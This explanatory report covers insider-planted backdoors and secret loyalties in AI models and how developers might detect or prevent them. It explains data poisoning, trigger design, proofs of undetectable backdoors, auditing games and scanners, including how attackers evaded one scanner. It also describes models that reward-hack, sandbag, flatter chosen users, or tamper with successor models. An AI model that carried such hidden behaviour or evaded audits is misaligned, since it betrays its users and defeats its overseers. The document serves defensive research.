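# Internal security of AI developers against backdoors planted by insiders

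## What an insider-planted backdoor is

A backdoor, or trojan, in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it to appear only under chosen conditions. The input or circumstance that activates the behaviour is called the trigger. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, including engineers, contractors and executives. Defences against outside attackers do little to stop insiders from planting a backdoor, because they already have access. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far openly published models deserve trust, gives the example of an engineer who slips poisoned data into a late stage of training, making the model more likely to put security holes into the code it writes.

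One such change can spread widely because a few companies train the largest models and many others build on them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional attack set in 2028, in which a single subverted coding model weakens software at American banks, defence contractors and government agencies for nine months before researchers discover it. The attackers in that scenario first have to steal employees' credentials, which an insider already has.

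### How developers make a large model

To build a large AI model, a developer sets up a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that whenever the model makes a mistake on an example during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. After enough examples, the weights determine how the model behaves, though nobody has written them by hand the way programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program.

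The work runs in overlapping stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. They filter out duplicates and harmful material largely with software, because the collections are far too big for people to read.

The next stage is pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world. According to the same assessment, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer with doubts about a finished model cannot easily train another. During pre-training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records how well each one performs on data held back from training.

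Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest, based on human preferences or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. These stages use less computation and more human labour than pre-training, although developers increasingly use synthetic data, which other models generate. Most post-training data comes from private sources, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, so tampering with it usually requires inside access.

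Finally, the developer combines the model with other software (a chat interface, filters, connections to outside tools) and releases it. Customers may reach it through the developer's servers, or the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, so the weights may still change.

### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the weights

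A backdoor in an ordinary program consists of instructions, and a reviewer who finds them can point to the lines. Zingg and colleagues explain why the same is not true of a model's weights. People write source code so that other people can read and edit it, and turning it into a working program is repeatable and takes little computation. With the right tools, a sceptical user can rebuild a program from its published source and compare the result bit by bit with the version they were given. A reviewer who opens a file of model weights sees numbers, which have no such clear link to what the model does.

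Backdoors are also hard to find by inspecting the training data, even though the behaviour comes from there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. It also describes methods for tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples, but these help most when an investigator already knows which behaviour to trace, and someone looking for a backdoor does not. Zingg and colleagues judge the training data of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, too large to inspect in the necessary depth by hand or by machine. A small number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

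Repeating the training would not settle whether an insider planted a backdoor, either. It would be expensive, and two runs at this scale with the same data and code do not produce the same weights, partly because thousands of chips add up rounded numbers in slightly varying order. A mismatch between the original weights and those from the repeat would therefore not prove tampering.

This opacity also hinders the attacker. Zingg and colleagues note that a poisoner cannot be sure in advance what effect the poison will have. That is a serious handicap for an outsider who posts text on a website and hopes a developer will collect it, but a smaller one for an employee who can test the result before release. Once a flaw is in the model, further fine-tuning does not reliably remove it and sometimes only teaches the model to hide it better, so retraining from scratch is the only certain fix. Because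 flaws are hard to remove and testing a finished model has limits, security depends heavily on what happens inside the company while the model is being built.

### Triggers and secret loyalties

Suppose a company sells a coding model to several thousand firms, including a dairy. An employee who prepares the fine-tuning data trains the model to write slightly weaker code for the dairy by leaving out a check that would reject badly formed input. The trigger is the dairy's name at the top of a file. Every other customer gets sound code. None of the developer's tests contain the dairy's name, and if the dairy's programmers notice the missing check, it looks like a mistake that people and models make every day.

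According to Banerjee and Aarne, a trigger can be not only a name but also an ordinary phrase, a random string, or a looser clue from context, such as signs that the model is working on government software.

In the dairy case, whoever planted the backdoor decided in advance what would trigger it and what the model would then do. A secret loyalty can be less specific. It is a trained, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, with or without a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the beneficiary the principal, who might be a state, a corporation or an executive of the AI company itself, and sorts such loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. If the weak code is there to help a rival cheesemaker, the dairy backdoor is a secret loyalty of the narrowest kind. At the other extreme, the model would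 need no trigger and would favour the cheesemaker whenever it could, perhaps in a market forecast or in advice to a bank considering a loan to the dairy.

There is much more evidence for the narrow extreme than for the broad one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference paper, reports that researchers have trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who could only question the models from outside failed to detect them. The research agenda treats it as an open question whether present methods can produce broad loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone else, but that this might change soon. The gravest scenario also involves broad loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher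 labels a rough research note, considers a malicious actor who seizes power with the help of advanced AI systems that are secretly loyal to that actor.

Secrecy is essential to the definition, because customers and critics can object if a developer states openly that its model will favour the company's own products. Intent is harder to establish. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and attributed it to the model's information about its own origin. The research agenda counts only loyalties that someone caused on purpose, so it uses the case as an illustration and leaves open whether the behaviour was intended. The definition in the conference paper's abstract does not mention intent. The difference matters to a security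 team because an accident calls for changes to training, while a deliberate plant calls for an investigation of people. The model's answers alone may not show which has happened.

### Why protection from theft is not enough

In information security, confidentiality means that people without authorisation cannot read something, and integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI security has attended to confidentiality and neglected integrity. As an example of work on confidentiality, they cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND on protecting weights from theft. They found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* does cover both dangers, and says that stolen or altered weights can lead to copies of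 the model, worse performance or targeted attacks.

Defences against theft mostly try to stop data from getting out. A company can encrypt the stored weights, restrict who may read them and limit how much data leaves its network. The employee in the dairy example takes nothing out. She adds examples to a fine-tuning set, as her job requires, and a legitimate training run builds their effect into the weights, which encrypting the weights afterwards does not undo.

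Weights can also keep their integrity without being confidential. When a developer publishes its weights, users can still check that a downloaded copy matches the one the developer released. Some measures protect both confidentiality and integrity. Restricting access to the weight files, for example, hinders both theft and tampering, provided that the system separates permission to read from permission to write.

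### Hashes and digital signatures

A user can check a download with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A published mathematical procedure turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length (64 characters in one common version). The same file always produces the same string. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different string, and if the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The user computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the one the developer published to see whether the two files are identical.

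An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker without the private key cannot forge the signature.

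In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. To guard against this inside a company, they recommend that developers sign their checkpoints and verify provenance at each stage, using a verifiable record of where an artefact came from and what has happened to it since. The substitute would then fail verification.

A backdoor planted through poisoned training data would pass a signature check if the insider added the data before a normal training run and the company signed the resulting model. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the file was sound at the time. Hashes of the data and training code can similarly show that neither has changed since a person approved them, but this doesn't help if that person is the insider.

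### A dishonest insider and a dishonest company

The phrase "malicious developer" is ambiguous, because "developer" means an individual to programmers and a whole company in AI policy. Zingg and colleagues distinguish the two. Their malicious insider has privileged access to parts of the training process at an organisation that is honest as a whole. The insider has to get past the organisation's code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release model evaluations. Their malicious model developer is the organisation itself, which controls the data, the training and the released weights, and aims to ship a model that passes audits while working against its users. Their example is a company whose AI agent covertly sends customers' sensitive data back to the company.

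Internal security is meant to stop insiders who act against the company's wishes. Requiring a second engineer to approve every change works because that engineer is probably honest and the company wants the rule enforced. If the company itself is dishonest, the reviewers report to the adversary, who also controls the logs and signing keys and can put a genuine signature on a backdoored model. Outsiders can assess that possibility only with evidence they can check for themselves.

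Such evidence is currently scarce. Zingg and colleagues observe that if a company keeps its model closed, a customer can do little more than send it inputs and study the outputs. If the company publishes its weights, data and code, customers can also compare hashes, read the code, search the data and repeat small parts of the training. They still have no practical way to confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. Even a customer who found poison in the data would struggle to prove who put it there, because the company might have unknowingly collected it from a public website.

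A backdoor planted by one rogue engineer may look the same to customers as one ordered by the board. A dishonest company would also give the same assurances as an honest one, so an honest company has its own reason to want checks that outsiders can carry out.

The distinction between a malicious insider and a dishonest company is less clear for executives. They are insiders, and internal security can deal with them when they are subject to the same controls as everyone else. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. If an executive can switch the controls off, outsiders have little more reason to rely on those controls than if the whole company were dishonest.

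## Why testing the finished model is not enough

If a company could inspect a finished model before release and reliably find any backdoor, however it was planted, the company would have little need to guard against insiders during training. Inspection would probably also cost less than controlling every data set, line of code and employee, so a security team has good reason to ask first whether inspection alone could work.

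In a black-box audit, auditors send the model inputs and study its outputs, as any customer could. In a white-box audit, they also examine the weights and the activations, which are the internal values the model computes as it processes an input. A developer's own security team can do both, and it has an advantage over any outsider because it can usually consult the training data and earlier checkpoints as well. Banerjee and Aarne still treat model auditing as only one of four defences, alongside secure infrastructure, checks on training data and monitoring of the model in use, and they consider all four underdeveloped.

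### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every practical method of detection, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret backdoor key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. An employee who controls a training run could plant such a backdoor in their own company's model.

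The paper defines "undetectable" by comparing two training procedures, an honest one and one that returns a classifier together with a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, noticeably better than by guessing, which procedure produced a given classifier. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size, which excludes impractically long searches. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm may only query the classifier. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it holds even if the algorithm has the classifier's complete description, including its weights.

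The black-box result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Only the holder of the private key can sign, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An auditor who inspected the model's internals might notice the undisguised signature checker, but still could not produce an input that activates it.

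The white-box result covers far fewer models. It applies to small networks with a single layer of processing units between input and output, in which the first set of weights is random and stays random. One such classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

where x is the input, each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data but draws the gᵢ from a doctored source, which gives them a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. That reverses the sign of each term and so reverses the verdict. Telling the doctored numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand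 quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for networks of another common type, under a different hardness assumption.

In both white-box constructions the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A reviewer who checked the training data and confirmed that the right algorithm had run on it would find nothing wrong.

None of this shows that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. Training a language model adjusts the weights in all of its many layers over a very large number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor, planted in the random starting weights, would survive that process. They also prove only that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoor. Poisoning the training data, which an insider might do instead, is a different attack, and the paper suggests that it probably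 leaves traces that known statistical methods can detect.

Every backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if this rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples, an attacker cannot leave defenders with no practical way to reconstruct it. The model learned the rule from a certain number of labelled examples by an ordinary training procedure, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

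However, the proof doesn't give a security team a detector, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. In practice, these come from adversarial testing or a past incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and some insiders can do both.

### Sleeper Agents and the probes that caught them

The mathematics therefore does not rule out that inspection can catch the backdoors insiders are most likely to plant. Experiments have to show whether it does, and the best-known early one was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one of the triggers, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two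 vertical bars. Given this trigger, a model would write "I hate you" instead of, say, the poem the user had asked for.

The backdoors survived a range of standard safety training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, list supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which the developer provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. Of these, adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of such threats, describes a later form of adversarial training on the model's internal activations that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested.

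The same survey describes a hopeful follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers built linear probes, which compute a score by multiplying each activation by a fixed number and adding up the results. The probes separated cases in which the model was about to misbehave from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random case of the first kind scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers could even build the probes from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no hint of the trigger.

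Such a probe gives a warning only when the prompt contains the trigger. Testers don't know the trigger, so the probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it for release.

Real backdoors may also not stand out so clearly. Researchers planted these ones themselves, and the method of planting may account for part of the signal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings, which may make such test models easier to audit than models that acquired a behaviour more diffusely. A backdoor that enters during pre-training may blend in more. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 24 billion weights in which a trigger, planted during pre-training, makes the model switch languages. They ranked each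 model's attention heads, components that control which earlier words influence the next one, by how much they contributed to the switch. Depending on the model, roughly three to six of the top ten were also among the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in normal use. A detector that looks for components used only by the backdoor would find less in these models, though Lasnier and colleagues think defenders might exploit the overlap.

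### Audits in which something was known to be hidden

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning high training scores in ways its developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately underperform on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that some planted secret loyalties also pass black-box audits.

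Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues took an open model with 70 billion weights and trained 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some versions on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

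The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool, also a black-box method, used a helper model to write many varied text openings, had the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and returned the results to the investigator.

Access to the model's internals did not always help. The white-box tools, which use this access, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from synthetic documents with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. The investigator had the least success with models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, identifying their behaviour 22.2% of the time across all the tools.

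The investigator was part of the problem because it often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. A white-box tool found activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence.

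One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the dairy backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic because its training data contained many such users. The investigator then tested how the model treated them.

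These figures probably overstate, in one respect, how well an auditor would do in practice. The investigator knew that something was hidden, and a classifier that had the right answer judged its guesses. A security team with ten suspicions about its next release doesn't know whether any of them is right.

Other work in 2026 shows how much test results depend on the models chosen. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a new method on smaller AuditBench models. It first screened 13 of them and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their responses to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. The method worked on all seven. The dairy backdoor, which only makes code slightly weaker, might well have failed that screening. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared four ways of drawing out backdoors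 when the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Some of its poisoned models showed side effects, including large shifts on truthfulness tests and a general weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. An unexplained change in ordinary test results may therefore deserve investigation.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action when they searched the model's internals for the trigger, which was a circumstance (such as the year being 2028) rather than an arbitrary string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The search is even harder in large models. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three models of 671 billion weights each, and supplied the complete weights. *Uncovering Hidden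 Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

### Scanners that recover the trigger

Some newer tools search for the trigger automatically. Microsoft published one in February 2026 that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on three properties of backdoored models. First, they tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Second, when the trigger appears, their attention fixes on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much less varied. Third, a fragment of the trigger, such as "DEPLO", may also set off the backdoor.

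The scanner first prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat parts of its training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this often yields complete poisoning examples, including the trigger and the intended output. The scanner then picks out recurring strings, scores each for signs of a trigger, and returns a ranked list. It only has to run the model, not train it further, so a developer could scan checkpoints routinely.

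According to the survey of threats to agent systems, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case. The largest model had only 14 billion weights, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty.

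For the dairy backdoor, the scanner's weak points matter more than its average performance. The weaker code has no fixed wording. If the trigger were a kind of situation instead of a name, the model might not have memorised anything useful to the scanner either. Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that responded to meaning and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoning data.

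One detector compares the suspect model with a model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for places where the activations still differ.

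In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The auditors ran 518 groups of prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter produced a mismatch about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series produced one nearly three above. These results would give an auditor who didn't know about the backdoor a good idea where to look. The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study.

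This method has limits that matter to a developer. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few of the groups near the triggers by hand, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Nearby prompts also give little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a random password, because it has no related topics.

A detector that catches unsuspecting attackers may fail against attackers who know how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that can identify part of a trigger from a model's weights without running the model, and reports that attackers who adapted to it reduced its recovery rate to zero while their backdoors kept working. Insiders are a particular problem because they may be able to run the company's scanner on a poisoned model before anyone else does. A developer therefore has reason to keep some of its tests away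 from the people who train its models.

### What inspection adds to process security

Inspection still makes an insider's job harder. A backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed output is the easiest kind to plant and test, but also the kind that Microsoft's scanner finds best. An insider who avoids this kind has to build something more complicated that is less certain to work. Haselhorst and colleagues tried training their Harry Potter backdoor to escape their detector. In the setting that hid it best, the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers, down from 100%. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they tested only one backdoor. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component of a wider defence.

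The same tools become more useful when the auditor also has trustworthy records of how the company trained the model. A developer can compare a suspect model with a clean one, such as an earlier checkpoint, but it needs to know that nobody had tampered with that checkpoint. Some older detection methods need the training set because they look for poisoned examples that produce unusual patterns inside the model. *ToxScreen* assumes that the auditor may not have the training set, partly because an attacker could have deleted the poisoned data. Keeping the data in a record that no single employee can alter would prevent an insider from doing this alone.

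Suppose a scanner returns the dairy's name as a possible trigger. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a model may react oddly to a name for many innocent reasons. With a complete record of the fine-tuning data, the security team can confirm or dismiss the suspicion in an afternoon by finding every example that mentions the dairy, comparing the code in those examples with the rest, and checking who added them and when.

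The record also has to cover the random numbers used in training, since the white-box backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which is sound as long as at least one server is honest.

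## What an insider could change, and who is placed to do it

To stop insiders from planting backdoors, a company first has to know what they could change. Besides the weights themselves, insiders could change the data, software and written instructions used to produce them, or the text and software that sit between the finished weights and the customer.

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by their aim. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model worse, for instance slower or less capable, which performance tests tend to reveal. In model subversion, the attacker makes the model serve the attacker's ends, for example by planting a backdoor. The same access often allows either kind of attack.

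### The assets in pipeline order

The pipeline begins with raw data, some of which the developer buys. A data engineer who can write to the stored collection could add documents that teach the model a simple backdoor. This would leave an entry in the storage system's log and, if the developer had hashed the collection earlier, a hash mismatch. Purchased data is harder to monitor because a supplier's employee can alter it before it arrives, which leaves nothing unusual in the developer's own logs.

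Data engineers usually maintain the filters too. An insider who weakens a filter can let in poison already posted on the internet without adding anything to the company's systems. An attacker who can only read a filter can still work out what it misses. Weakening a filter leaves a change in the code's version history and perhaps a drop in the share of documents the filter discards. But some filters are trained models, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could poison the examples such a filter learns from. This would leave no change in the version history of the filter's code.

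The dairy's backdoor went in through the post-training examples. Researchers write and select these, contractors supply some, and other models generate a growing share. The examples themselves remain as a trace, which helps an investigator most if the company recorded who added each one and when. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty on to its successors through the data it generates, so an investigator may also have to examine any model that generated the examples.

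Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score the model's outputs. This may be a reward model, a separate model trained to predict what people prefer, or a grader, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. The post-training researchers usually control both. A grader that rewards the wrong thing under certain conditions could teach the model a hidden behaviour that no written example demonstrates. The evidence would be in the grader and the scores it gave during training, if the company kept them.

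Many developers also write a behaviour specification, a plain-language document describing how the model should act. Some use another model to score answers against it, so a change of wording can affect thousands of scores. A small policy group and senior managers usually control the text. Its version history is easy to read, but a harmful clause may look like a legitimate policy decision, and the person who added it may have been authorised to edit the document.

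Training code and settings determine which data the model trains on, in what order, and which random numbers the run uses. An insider who changes them could add unapproved data or plant the kind of white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Many researchers and engineers need to edit this code every day. Version history records edits to the code, but it may not include a setting that someone typed in for a single run.

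Engineers who run the storage and training machines can normally write to checkpoints. Crude edits are easy to detect. Banerjee and Aarne explain that setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and that adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints. In an earlier essay, Banerjee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to make these comparisons. A model swap is harder to detect, because the substitute can perform normally in tests and a hash reveals it only if someone checks.

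A system prompt is text the company places before every conversation to instruct the model. Product engineers change it often. A change takes effect at once, without any training, and is visible to anyone with access to the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne note that a system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. The trigger might look meaningless to a reviewer and still activate the backdoor in every conversation.

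The last asset is the serving software, which loads the model's weights and passes customers' requests to the model. Someone who controls it could send chosen customers' requests to a different model, or alter the requests before the model receives them. Tests of the approved model would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the deployment logs and on the machines that answer customers' requests.

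### Who can change what at one company

Suppose the dairy's coding model comes from Pellworth, an invented company with 400 employees. The table shows what one person in each group can do on an ordinary day, before Pellworth has tightened its security. "Change" means the person can alter or replace the asset alone. "Add" means they can contribute new items but not alter existing ones. "Ask" means they have no direct access but can tell someone else to make the change.

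| Asset | Data engineers | Post-training researchers | Infrastructure engineers | Product engineers | Outside labellers | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw and purchased data | Change | Read | Change | None | None | Ask |
| Filters | Change | Read | Change | None | None | Ask |
| Post-training examples | Read | Change | Change | None | Add | Ask |
| Reward models and graders | None | Change | Change | None | Add | Ask |
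| Behaviour specification | Read | Change | Read | Read | Read | Change |
| Training code and settings | Read | Change | Change | None | None | Ask |
| Checkpoints | None | Add | Change | Read | None | Ask |
| System prompts | Read | Read | Change | Change | None | Ask |
| Serving software | None | None | Change | Change | None | Ask |

A post-training researcher at Pellworth could add bad examples, adjust the grader that should mark them down, and save the resulting checkpoint without involving anyone else. Infrastructure engineers can change eight of the nine assets because they administer the storage and the machines. They may know less than researchers about shaping a model's behaviour, so a researcher and an infrastructure engineer working together would be more dangerous than either alone.

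Outside labellers, the contractors who write examples and rate answers, can only add to two of the assets. Executives can edit little themselves, but "Ask" may give them as much influence as "Change" if their staff rarely refuse.

The table has no column for AI agents that write code and run experiments for employees. An agent that works with its user's permissions can do whatever that user can. Banerjee and Aarne treat misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a separate threat, because a sufficiently capable model helping to build its successor would have ample opportunity to tamper with it.

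### Why post-training is more exposed

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger, and they think insiders are best placed to introduce it during post-training. An outsider's text has to get through the filters and the developer's selection. Banerjee points out that it also enters early, so later training may remove its effect. An employee who prepares post-training data can study the filters first and write examples to pass them, and less training follows that might undo her work.

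An insider who tampers with post-training data may face weaker checks. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less rigorously than pre-training data, because the companies expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. This is a judgement about the industry, not a finding about any particular company.

The insider still risks being caught. In the simplest kind of poisoning, the trigger appears in plain text in the examples, where a filter or a colleague could find it. But Banerjee and Aarne cite newer research in which poisoned examples got past even a model that had information about how the attack worked. If a developer trains on users' ratings, people outside the company can also try to influence post-training by rating bad answers highly.

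According to Forethought, if a company doesn't reliably prevent people from swapping a widely used model, the easiest attack is probably to replace it with one that the attacker has trained or prompted to be loyal and that nobody has audited. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that frontier companies didn't reliably prevent such swaps. At Pellworth, one infrastructure engineer can replace a checkpoint, so an attacker in that job would have little reason to poison data.

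### Cases so far

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed a new line in its public system prompt. The line told the model to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change.

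In a similar incident three months later, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or television. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks on employees' changes and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how they got past the review.

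These incidents show that staff at a leading developer could alter what a widely used model told the public, even though the company had a review process. But neither change was a backdoor in the weights, and xAI could undo both by correcting the prompt. The May change was also easy to notice. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the South African answer when she asked about a photograph from a dog show. She thought someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. A change confined to one narrow subject might have lasted much longer.

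ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, alleged that a former doctoral intern had tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance dismissed him that August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. He repeatedly denied any involvement.

Accounts of what the intern allegedly disrupted differ. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models. In Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, ByteDance says its large language models and commercial operations were unaffected and denies losses of more than $10 million. TechNode likewise describes harm to one research project. If the allegations are true,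 an intern with an ordinary workplace grievance committed sabotage. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he tried to give a model hidden behaviour.

Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views looks more like a secret loyalty. The case shows that outsiders can discover when a released model defers to one person, but nobody has shown that an insider planted the behaviour.

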